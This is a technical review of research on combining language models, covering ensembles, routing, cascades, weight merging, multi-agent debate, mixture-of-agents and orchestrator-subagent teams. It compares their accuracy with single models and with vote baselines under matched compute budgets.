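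The shared failure rates are estimated from few events, and their 95% confidence intervals are 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and 2.6% to 17.6% for programming. For free-response science, a panel of five models judged the answers, and β ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

The mathematics ceiling also depends on which models are in the pool. Chen excluded variants that reason at length, and the best remaining model scored 83.6%. The four open reasoning models in Althoubi's study, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, scored about 95% to 96% on the full MATH-500 when answering each question once. Adding such a model to the pool would probably lower β below 5.2%.

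Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models' errors. Chen proves that this average can't determine β for three or more models. The two pools below, built from an example in the proof, each contain models 1, 2 and 3. The four types of question each make up a quarter of the test.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Models wrong on type 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Models wrong on type 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
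| Models wrong on type 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Models wrong on type 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy of each model | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between any two models' errors | 0 | 0 |
| Shared failure rate | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy with perfect selection | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, two-option questions | 25% | 75% |

In both pools, any two models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, exactly as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Pool A has the higher ceiling, but its majority vote is far worse. The shared failure rate therefore sets the maximum possible gain, but it is not enough to predict how much of that gain a vote will achieve.

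In the real pool, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.1% for mathematics, less than half the observed 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs and got steadily worse as Chen added models. For programming, the observed rate was about three times the predicted one.

Chen also tested actual votes within all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points below on an easier mix.

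Voting across models did better when Chen matched the models for accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a vote among three answers from different models beat a vote among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Both votes used the same number of answers, so this is evidence that the models complement each other, though the costs may have differed. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

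### Routing and cascades

Routing chooses a model before any model answers, while a cascade tries models in turn until it accepts an answer. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) separates both from methods that collect complete answers and then combine them. A router needs to run only one model per question, but it has to predict which model will answer best.

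Chen's routers couldn't choose the right model for each question reliably enough to help. On the easier mix of tests, the best single model scored 92.3%, and perfect routing would have scored 96.7%. A router trained on the wording of the questions achieved about 9% of that possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two trained routers that were more powerful did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a description of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

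Chen concludes that combinations rarely beat the best single model on checkable tasks unless the question clearly indicates which model to use. The routing evidence covers fewer models than the 67 in the headline, because Chen trained no routers on the larger pool. Chen also didn't train one for the multiple-choice science questions, where perfect selection would have added 15 points.

Routing can save money even if it doesn't raise the maximum accuracy. Under a fixed budget, the best rule scores each model by its expected accuracy on that type of question minus λ times its price, then picks the model with the highest score. Here λ is the value of a cent in accuracy points. Suppose λ is 2, a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and a strong one costs 10. On an easy question where their accuracies are 80% and 90%, the scores are 78 and 70, so the rule picks the cheap model. On a hard question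 where their accuracies are 40% and 75%, the scores are 38 and 55, so it picks the strong one.

Chen's cascade had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when disagreement among the answers exceeded a threshold. On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than passing on questions at random with the same budget. The cascade made answers cheaper at accuracy levels between those of the two models, and this benefit shrank towards zero as Chen made the measure of agreement less informative.

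### A law of multi-model collaboration

The strongest claim for combining models comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*. They measured how well 71 open base models predicted a fixed set of texts. For each text, they gave a pool the loss of whichever member had predicted that text best. They then searched for the pools with the lowest average loss for their total number of parameters, *P*, in billions, and fitted these curves:

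single model: loss = 1.11/*P*^0.358 + 2.21

pool of models: loss = 2.02/*P*^0.350 + 1.25

The final number in each formula is the floor that loss approaches as *P* grows. The pool's floor is 43% lower, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that pools can outperform any single model.

The curves show diminishing returns. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the pool's predicted loss from 2.15 to 1.65, and going to 1,000 billion lowers it only to 1.43. The two exponents are almost equal, so the pool's advantage comes from its lower floor. That floor is extrapolated to unlimited parameters from a fixed set of 71 models.

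Mixing model families accounts for some of the advantage. Pairs from the same family had a floor of 2.23, no better than single models, while pairs from different families had a floor of 2.04. Most of the fall to 1.25 therefore requires pools of more than two models.

The main weakness is the selection rule, which picks the best model for each text only after scoring the text. No real system can identify that model in advance, and Lu and colleagues present their result as a theoretical limit. Like the coverage curves from repeated sampling, the result assumes a perfect selector.

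For predicting text, a real system could get closer than this suggests. If it averages the probabilities that *m* models give to a whole text, the average is at least 1/*m* of the best model's probability, so its total loss is at most ln *m* above the best model's. For 71 models, that is 4.3 nats over the whole text, which matters little for a long text and a lot for a short one. But the system must run every model, and averaging works because each new word provides evidence about which models have been predicting well. A system that answers questions gets no such evidence before it has to choose an answer, so a lower loss under this rule doesn't imply a similar gain in correct answers.

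### Merging weights

Developers can avoid running several models by merging their weights, another name for their parameters. The simplest method averages each parameter across the models. Another adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i(θ_i − θ_base),

where θ_base is the base model's parameters, θ_i is the parameters of fine-tuned model *i*, and λ_i sets how much of its change to keep. A developer might fine-tune one copy of a model on legal text and another on code, then combine the two changes. The same arithmetic can merge reward models.

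These methods normally require models with the same architecture and a common starting point. Two networks can perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. If unit 1 responds to French and unit 2 to code in one network, and the roles are reversed in the other, averaging the networks produces two units that each respond weakly to both.

Merging parameters also differs from averaging answers, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. The merged model generates its own answers, so the shared failure rate of the original models doesn't limit it. It might solve a question that they all get wrong, or lose the ability to solve one that they all get right. Each answer takes about as much computation as one from a single original model, so the fair comparison is with one model fine-tuned on all of the original models' training data.

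## Models that read and revise one another's answers

The shared failure rate doesn't limit models that read one another's answers, because one of them may then write an answer that none of them gave at first. But a model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one after reading the others' answers, and the reading and rewriting use extra computation.

### Debate and mixture-of-agents

In a debate, several agents first answer a question separately. Each agent then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and answers the question again. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote.

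Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and three agents have to work out the original price. Agent A divides 80 by 0.8 and gets $100. Agents B and C add 20% of $80 and get $96, so an immediate vote returns the wrong answer. In a round of debate, B and C might compare their working with A's, notice that a 20% discount on $96 gives $76.80, and change their answer to $100. But A might switch to $96 because the other two agree.

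In mixture-of-agents, several models, called proposers, each draft an answer, and an aggregator reads all the drafts and writes the final version. If three proposers draft a letter asking a landlord to fix a boiler, one may cite the lease, another may set a deadline and the third may have the best tone. The aggregator can combine all three strengths, whereas a vote would not work because no two letters would be the same. In versions with more than two layers, the proposers read all the drafts and write new ones before the aggregator writes the final version. With six proposers and one aggregator, two layers take seven model calls and three layers take 13.

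Yilun Du and colleagues introduced debate between language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Their debates were more accurate than a single step-by-step answer from the same model, according to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). But a debate with three agents and two rounds generates six answers. When Huang and colleagues later compared debate with self-consistency on school mathematics problems, using the same number of answers for each, debate was no more accurate.

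Mixture-of-agents also had impressive early results. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) combined six open models in three layers and reported a length-controlled win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The strongest of the six, WizardLM 8x22B, scored 51.3% alone. The combination beat GPT-4o, and a two-layer version scored 59.3%. Some versions performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo at half the cost.

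### One strong model or a mix

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether these gains come from different models contributing different strengths. They replaced the six proposers with six samples from WizardLM alone and kept the same aggregator, a method they called Self-MoA. Its win rate was 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the two-layer mix. It also slightly exceeded the published score of the three-layer mix, with seven calls instead of 13.

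The reason appears to be the quality of the drafts. The six models' individual win rates ranged from 25% to 53% and averaged 37%, so most of the drafts were much worse than WizardLM's. In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that the final answer improved when the drafts were better and when they were more varied. The best results usually came from high-quality drafts with fairly little variety.

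They also tested three small models that each specialised in one kind of task. The table shows accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what code does (CRUX) and competition mathematics (MATH).

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the test | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, same aggregator as the mixes | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
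| Self-MoA, best model also aggregates | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

No mix beat Self-MoA on any individual test. On MATH, though, even the best version of Self-MoA barely improved on a single answer from the mathematics model. Self-MoA also had the advantage of using the model already known to be best at each test. When Li and colleagues combined the three kinds of task into one test, two of the mixes beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

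The original mixture-of-agents work had also tried a single model for all the drafts, with less success. Li and colleagues suspect that it used a weaker model, which the original paper doesn't name. Their results show that a high score for a mix is not evidence that the mixing helped, though they don't rule out gains from mixing models of similar quality that make different mistakes.

### Matching the budget

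Self-MoA and the two-layer mix make the same number of calls, so comparing them is a reasonable test of mixing. A debate benefits from voting on several answers as well as from any discussion, so comparing it with a single answer doesn't show what the discussion adds. To measure that, we have to let the single model make as many calls as the debate does.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, provides a formula for the size of that budget. Suppose *K* agents answer in each of *T* rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest answers. The debate then uses as many tokens as

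*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) · *K*(*K* − 1) · *r*

independent answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary call. With a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers, *r* is 0.2. Three agents debating for two rounds then use as many tokens as 7.2 independent answers, so the fair opponent is a vote among seven. Five agents debating for three rounds use as many as 23.

*PACE* also audits the published results of nine studies covering 516 multi-agent set-ups. Five of the studies compared their systems with both a greedy answer, which uses the model's most likely token at each step, and a sampled baseline, such as a vote among independent answers. The multi-agent systems beat the greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these advantages disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 had been large enough to distinguish from noise.

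Multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines, and beat them in 26% of comparisons. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against budget-matched ones, but the budget-matched comparisons came from only two studies.

The nine studies are not a representative sample, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges. Six were sceptical audits, and one study supplied more than a third of the set-ups. Leaving that study out reduces the overall deficit to 2.9 points. The results also varied widely between studies. Under the statistical model in *PACE*, a new study with a baseline score of 50% could plausibly find anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 3. Results may also depend on who runs the test. One multi-agent method beat the baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but trailed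 them by 2.4 points in a later audit.

One of the nine studies, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), clearly shows how the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. It ran debates among five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven tests. The table averages the results over both models and all seven tests.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Vote among five answers, no discussion | 74.7% |
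| Debate, two rounds | 71.5% |
| Debate, three rounds | 69.5% |
| Debate, five rounds | 69.1% |
| A central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 63.2% |

Voting on the answers that the agents gave before the debate adds over 7 points compared with a single answer. A two-round debate starts from those same answers and uses more computation, but it seems to add only 4.5 points, about 3 fewer than voting. More rounds made the results worse, and the central agent did worse than a single answer.

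Debate's average deficit is larger than its typical one. About half of it comes from one result on simple arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with voting and 76% with debate. Debate did better than voting in six of the 14 combinations of model and test, worse in seven and equally well in one. The median difference was less than one percentage point.

Choi and colleagues found much the same with a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the tests. They also gave the agents different roles. On medical questions, a team whose roles included doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% after debating and 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, a team whose roles included mathematician and lawyer scored 80.3% after debating and 93.7% by voting.

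### What discussion can add

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion when every agent starts with the same evidence. If the agents receive only the question, their messages depend only on the question and chance, so the messages can't contain information about the right answer that wasn't already in the question.

In *PACE*, *X* is the evidence that all agents share, *X*₁ to *X*_K is what each agent alone receives, *Y* is the right answer and *H* is the full transcript of the discussion. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

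*I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*_K | *X*).

If the agents have no useful private evidence, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a similar argument to compare a team with one agent that has the full context. That agent could write the team's messages itself and then do whatever their readers would do, so the best possible use of the full context is at least as good as the best possible use of the messages.

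Both arguments concern an ideal reader, and a language model isn't one. The agents who answered $96 had all the information they needed to find the right price, but they needed to do more work, and reading A's answer might have prompted them to do it. Discussion is one way to use computation, and others include sampling more answers and thinking for longer. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the theorem doesn't show which of these works best for the same number of tokens.

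Choi and colleagues go further by modelling how agents change their minds, treating each agent's belief as a tally. Suppose each of five agents starts with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and so gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a mark for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the expected tally becomes six to four, which is still 60%. In this model, discussion can move individual agents towards or away from the right answer, but it doesn't change their average accuracy.

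If five such agents answer independently, a majority vote improves on this average and is right 68% of the time. If they instead copy one another until they all agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. Discussion can therefore make the vote less accurate without making the average agent worse.

The model assumes that agents only count one another's answers. This is a strong assumption, because the main hope for debate is that agents check one another's reasoning. But Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over successive rounds, as the model predicts. They then tried to make the agents favour right answers. In one version, agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen and two rounds of debate, this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

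The effect of discussion can also depend on how accurate the agents are at the start. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. If a share *p* is right before the round, the change is

0.3 · (1 − *p*) − 0.1 · *p*.

The gains and losses cancel when *p* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Discussion raises accuracy below that threshold and lowers it above.

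| Accuracy at the start | After one round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

This is one reason a method that helped weak models might harm stronger ones. (Kim and colleagues report a similar reversal on tool-using tasks, at a single-agent accuracy of about 45%.) But the threshold depends on the correction and error rates, which a better model may also improve. The formula also assumes that these rates stay the same however many of the other agents are right, and it describes the average agent rather than the vote.

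A reliable check on proposed changes would raise the threshold. If a program accepted every correction and blocked 80% of the harmful changes, only 2% of the agents with correct answers would switch to wrong ones in each round, and the threshold would rise to 94%. For a fair comparison, the single model would then need access to the same program.

Discussion is more clearly useful when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each know one random binary digit and must decide whether the sum of the three digits is odd. One agent alone, or any two together, can only guess. Voting on random guesses doesn't help, but all three can work out the answer by sharing their digits.

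Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a selection task in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. The shared evidence favoured the wrong candidate, so the agents had to pool their private evidence to find the right one. A single model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The debating agents were right 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote among agents with partial evidence but below the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. Discussion could therefore help when agents hold different evidence, but this small model couldn't use that opportunity.

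### Two studies that disagree

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of a company there. They used Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5. They gave a single agent and each kind of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. In the sequential team shown in the table, a planner divided the question into steps and agents worked through them in order. Scores are averages over two sets of questions and all four models.

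| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams clearly outperformed a single agent only at 100 tokens, where neither approach had room for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the best average, though its lead over debate shrank to less than a point. Most of the improvement from extra thinking came before 1,000 tokens.

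Contrary to the average results, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the ordinary single agent on the harder set of questions, by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela found that single Gemini agents often stopped thinking long before the limit. Prompting the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering closed much of the gap at most limits. Some of debate's advantage may therefore have come from getting the model to use more of the tokens it was allowed.

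The single agent and the sequential team also failed in different ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes away from the question.

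The sequential team did better than a single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones. This fits their theory that a single agent has the advantage only if it can make good use of its context. But adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead, so the team's advantage doesn't extend to every long or messy document.

A month later, Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 34 configurations of four methods, mainly on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and matched the methods by estimated running time. The highest scores for Llama 3.1 70B, with up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, were:

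| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | one call | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

At comparable running times, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 2.7. Self-consistency levelled off at about 10 samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest setting. Self-consistency was still the best choice when the available computation was less than about three times that needed for one answer.

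All the proposers in these runs were copies of one model, so the result agrees with Self-MoA and is not evidence for mixing models. In a separate test, three 70-billion-parameter proposers in two layers scored 70.1%. A four-layer team with two additional 8-billion-parameter proposers scored 67.5%. The aggregator's size mattered far less than the proposers' size.

Differences in the models and baselines probably explain part of the disagreement. Llama 3.1 isn't trained to reason at length, and when Wunderlich and colleagues asked it to refine its own answer repeatedly, accuracy fell below that of a single answer. Reading other attempts may help such a model improve its answer when rereading its own doesn't. The models in Tran and Kiela's experiments could continue one line of reasoning, and dividing a fixed thinking budget among several agents left less for each. Tran and Kiela also compared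 teams with longer thinking, while Wunderlich and colleagues compared them with voting.

The tasks differ too. On multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU-Pro, a model that reads several worked solutions may recognise the best one. A question that depends on a chain of facts has no list of options, and an early error can make every later step wrong. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

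The ranking of methods also depends on whether the budget is measured in total tokens, as it would be for a customer who pays by the token, or in processor time. A model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time. Under Wunderlich and colleagues' formulas and hardware assumptions, the large model takes about as long to write one token as to read 12 or 13. Debate and mixture-of-agents involve a lot of reading, so they compare better on processor time than on total tokens.

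An experiment in *PACE*, also on MMLU-Pro but with Llama 3.1 8B and 250 questions, indicates how large this effect can be. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted only the tokens that the models wrote, debate went from 1.5 points behind to 0.2 ahead, and mixture-of-agents went from 7.2 points behind to 4.8. The change in accounting thus shifted the results by about two points, similar to the gains that Wunderlich and colleagues reported. It doesn't explain the whole difference for mixture-of-agents, which may need a stronger model to aggregate the answers.

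The same experiment included a placebo debate, in which agents read messages about unrelated questions. It scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate, so the content of the agents' messages accounted for little of the benefit. After real debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

Chance may account for some of Wunderlich and colleagues' result. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, though comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because all the methods answered the same questions. They also report the best of several settings for each method. In a *PACE* simulation with no true difference between the systems, picking the best of 20 designs on 100 questions overstated its advantage by 6.9 points on average. With 1,000 questions, the bias would be about a third as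 large, or roughly two points. Self-consistency's score also comes from its best setting, but it has only one setting to vary, the number of samples, while debate and mixture-of-agents each have two. Running the winning settings on new questions would show how much of the gain remains.

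## Dividing a task among several agents

Developers can give each agent a different part of a task and combine the results, whereas in a vote or a debate every agent works on the whole question.

### What division adds and what it costs

Suppose someone wants to compare the debts of 12 companies, each with an annual report of 60,000 tokens. Together the reports come to 720,000 tokens, which may be more than the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Voting doesn't help, because every voter would have to read all the reports. But 12 agents can read one report each, at the same time, and send back summaries of 500 tokens. The agent that writes the comparison then reads only 6,000 tokens. Dividing a task also lets agents use different tools or private data.

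Dividing a task also has obvious drawbacks. If one company counts leases as debt and another doesn't, neither agent can notice the mismatch, and their summaries may not mention it. Agents may also duplicate work, such as looking up the same exchange rate. Errors accumulate too, as they do over a long series of steps. If each summary independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 summaries are right is only 54%.

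Separate roles don't always require separate agents. Li argues that one agent can reproduce a team if the team's members can take turns without losing information, share everything they have seen and use the same model. One agent can't reproduce a team that needs truly parallel work, private information, opposing goals or different models. Li replaced teams of three or four GPT-4o-mini agents with a single call that went through the same roles in order. The single call scored 92% on school mathematics, against the team's 94%, and 88% on questions that require combining several facts, against the team's 84%. Across these and a programming test, the single call used 54% fewer tokens on average and took half as long. The inputs were short, so there was little to gain from dividing the tasks.

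### An orchestrator with subagents

In a common design, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among several subagents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a version with three subagents, which works as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the task and divides it into parts.
2. Each subagent works on its own part, with up to three rounds of reasoning and tool use.
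3. The subagents report to the orchestrator but not to one another.
4. The orchestrator checks the reports and either assigns more work, for up to five rounds in all, or writes the final answer.

In a financial task about a merger, one subagent covered news and regulation, another searched company filings, and the third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered them less thoroughly.

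The same structure wasted effort in Plancraft, a test in which agents craft objects in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

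These systems can use far more tokens than a single agent. Kim and colleagues give a figure of 15 times as many, citing Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, but they don't give the baseline. They also draw on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which lists 14 kinds of failure, including poorly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results.

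If a team mixes strong and weak models, the strong ones seem more useful as subagents. In web-search tests with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, using the stronger model for the subagents rather than the orchestrator raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. But mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

### Which tasks gained and lost

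The April 2026 version of Kim and colleagues' study covers nine models and 260 combinations of model, task set and system. The systems are single agents and four kinds of team. Centralised teams have an orchestrator. In independent teams, agents work separately and the system simply joins their outputs. In decentralised teams, agents exchange findings until they reach a consensus. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let subagents talk to one another.

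The table shows average success rates. The researchers used only 20 tasks for each of the last two rows, so those results are less certain.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Web search | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
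| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Decentralised teams did best on office tasks, scoring 66.4%, and raised the web search score to 34.7%. All four kinds of team beat the single agent on financial analysis but did worse than it on Minecraft and software. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, the relative change in performance from using a team was −0.3%.

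Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parts that agents can work on separately, and hurt when each step depends on the last. The financial and Minecraft examples fit this well. But the study doesn't measure divisibility independently of the results, and six sets of tasks are too few to test the explanation properly.

The study was also meant to give single agents and teams equal budgets, but its figures conflict. It reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every system. Yet centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The listed settings also allow a single agent 10 iterations but a team 45 (three subagents with three iterations in each of five rounds). Even if the 4,800 tokens exclude messages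 between agents, total token use was unequal. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the teams' gain on financial analysis, though teams did worse than single agents on Minecraft despite having more of it.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures use the tokens in each run to estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. In the study's statistical model, the token-based measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

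Errors in which agents left out information they had already established occurred at a rate of 16% to 25% in single agents, 24% in independent teams, 11% in decentralised teams and 8% in centralised ones. Checking and combining the findings therefore appears to help. But more communication was not always better. Failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

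Independent teams did badly partly because nothing in the system compared the agents' answers, even by majority vote. Their results therefore aren't evidence against self-consistency, which relies on such a vote.

### Larger teams and stronger agents

A larger team has to share its budget among more agents and spend more of it on messages. Kim and colleagues fitted this curve to the total number of turns, where *n* is the number of agents:

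turns = 2.72 · (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn would get about 200 tokens with three agents, 70 with six and 31 with ten. A single agent takes about seven turns, so it could spend 670 tokens on each. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents.

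That limit is an extrapolation. The main experiments used at most four agents, and the curve mixes the effect of team size with that of team structure. For example, independent teams of three took 11 turns, while decentralised teams of three took 26. The best size evidently depends on the model and structure. When the researchers varied team size from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size, and its centralised teams gained less and less beyond five.

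Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Such a ceiling makes sense because a more capable agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while coordination still takes as much work. But the 45% figure is doubtful. Decentralised teams outperformed a single agent on office tasks even though the agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, while centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

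The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold depends on the estimated effect of adding agents when the single agent's score is average, and the confidence interval for that effect includes zero. The tendency for teams to help less as the single agent improves also lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks (*p* = 0.105). The effect that remained significant was that success rates were generally higher where single agents did well, which is little evidence of whether teams help.

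Results from three newer models are broadly consistent with a ceiling. On web search, the best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The study's formula correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held out from the original data, but it was wrong for all three newer models, where it predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

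### An S-shaped curve for a thousand agents

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried far larger teams. They arranged GPT-3.5 agents in networks of "actors", which write and revise an answer, and "critics", which tell the next actor how to improve it. The agents pass on only the latest version of the answer, not the discussion behind it. In a fully connected network, the amount the last agent must read therefore grows in proportion to the number of actors rather than to its square.

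One study with more than 1,000 agents reported that quality followed a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. This is an unusually direct claim of increasing returns, at least over the lower half of the curve.

The number of agents includes critics as well as actors, and every connection between two actors has its own critic. A fully connected network of 45 actors has 990 connections, so it contains 1,035 agents. Doubling the number of actors roughly quadruples the number of critics. Quality could therefore rise steeply with the number of actors but much more slowly with the money spent.

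The comparison with a single agent wasn't on an equal budget either, and the results for small networks were uneven. With about four actors, a randomly connected network scored 68.8% on MMLU, compared with 35.4% for a single step-by-step answer. But the questions have four options, so the single agent scored only about 10 points above guessing, and some of the gain may reflect a poor baseline. On a basic programming test, all six network structures scored between 37.2% and 55.5%, below the single agent's 61.0%.

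### When many agents beat one stronger agent

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a mathematical model to work out when a team should outperform a single agent on a fixed budget. In the model, many agents answer the same yes-or-no question. Small groups take majority votes and pass the results up to other groups, until one answer remains.

The hierarchy is useful because context windows are limited. An agent with room for 100,000 tokens can read only 50 reports of 2,000 tokens each, but a hierarchy can combine any number of them. Liu and colleagues prove that a hierarchy has no advantage without this limit. Tran and Kiela argued much the same about teams in general.

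What matters in the model is each agent's edge, the number of points by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. When accuracy is close to 50%, a vote among five independent agents multiplies their edge by 1.875, so 52% accuracy becomes about 53.7%. In general, one level of voting multiplies a small edge by

α = γ · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · *g*),

where *g* is the multiplier for independent votes, ρ is the probability that the whole group shares one vote, and γ is the reliability of messages. If agents misread a share ε of the votes they receive, γ is 1 − 2ε.

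The team has to meet two conditions:

- α must be greater than 1, or each level of voting brings the answer closer to a coin toss.
- Using five times as many agents must raise the edge by more than giving a single agent five times as much computation.

With independent votes and perfect messages, groups of five have a multiplier of 1.875. If the group shares one vote 30% of the time and agents misread 5% of votes, the multiplier falls to 1.45. If agents misread 20%, the multiplier falls to 0.97, and adding levels makes the final answer worse. This sudden change from improvement to collapse is the "phase transition" in the paper's title.

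The theory doesn't predict increasing returns. The multiplier for a group of *b* agents can't exceed √*b*, so 100 times as many agents can raise the edge at most tenfold, and doubling the number raises it by at most 41%. If a single agent's edge grows at least as fast as the square root of its computation, the team's edge can't grow faster than the single agent's in this model.

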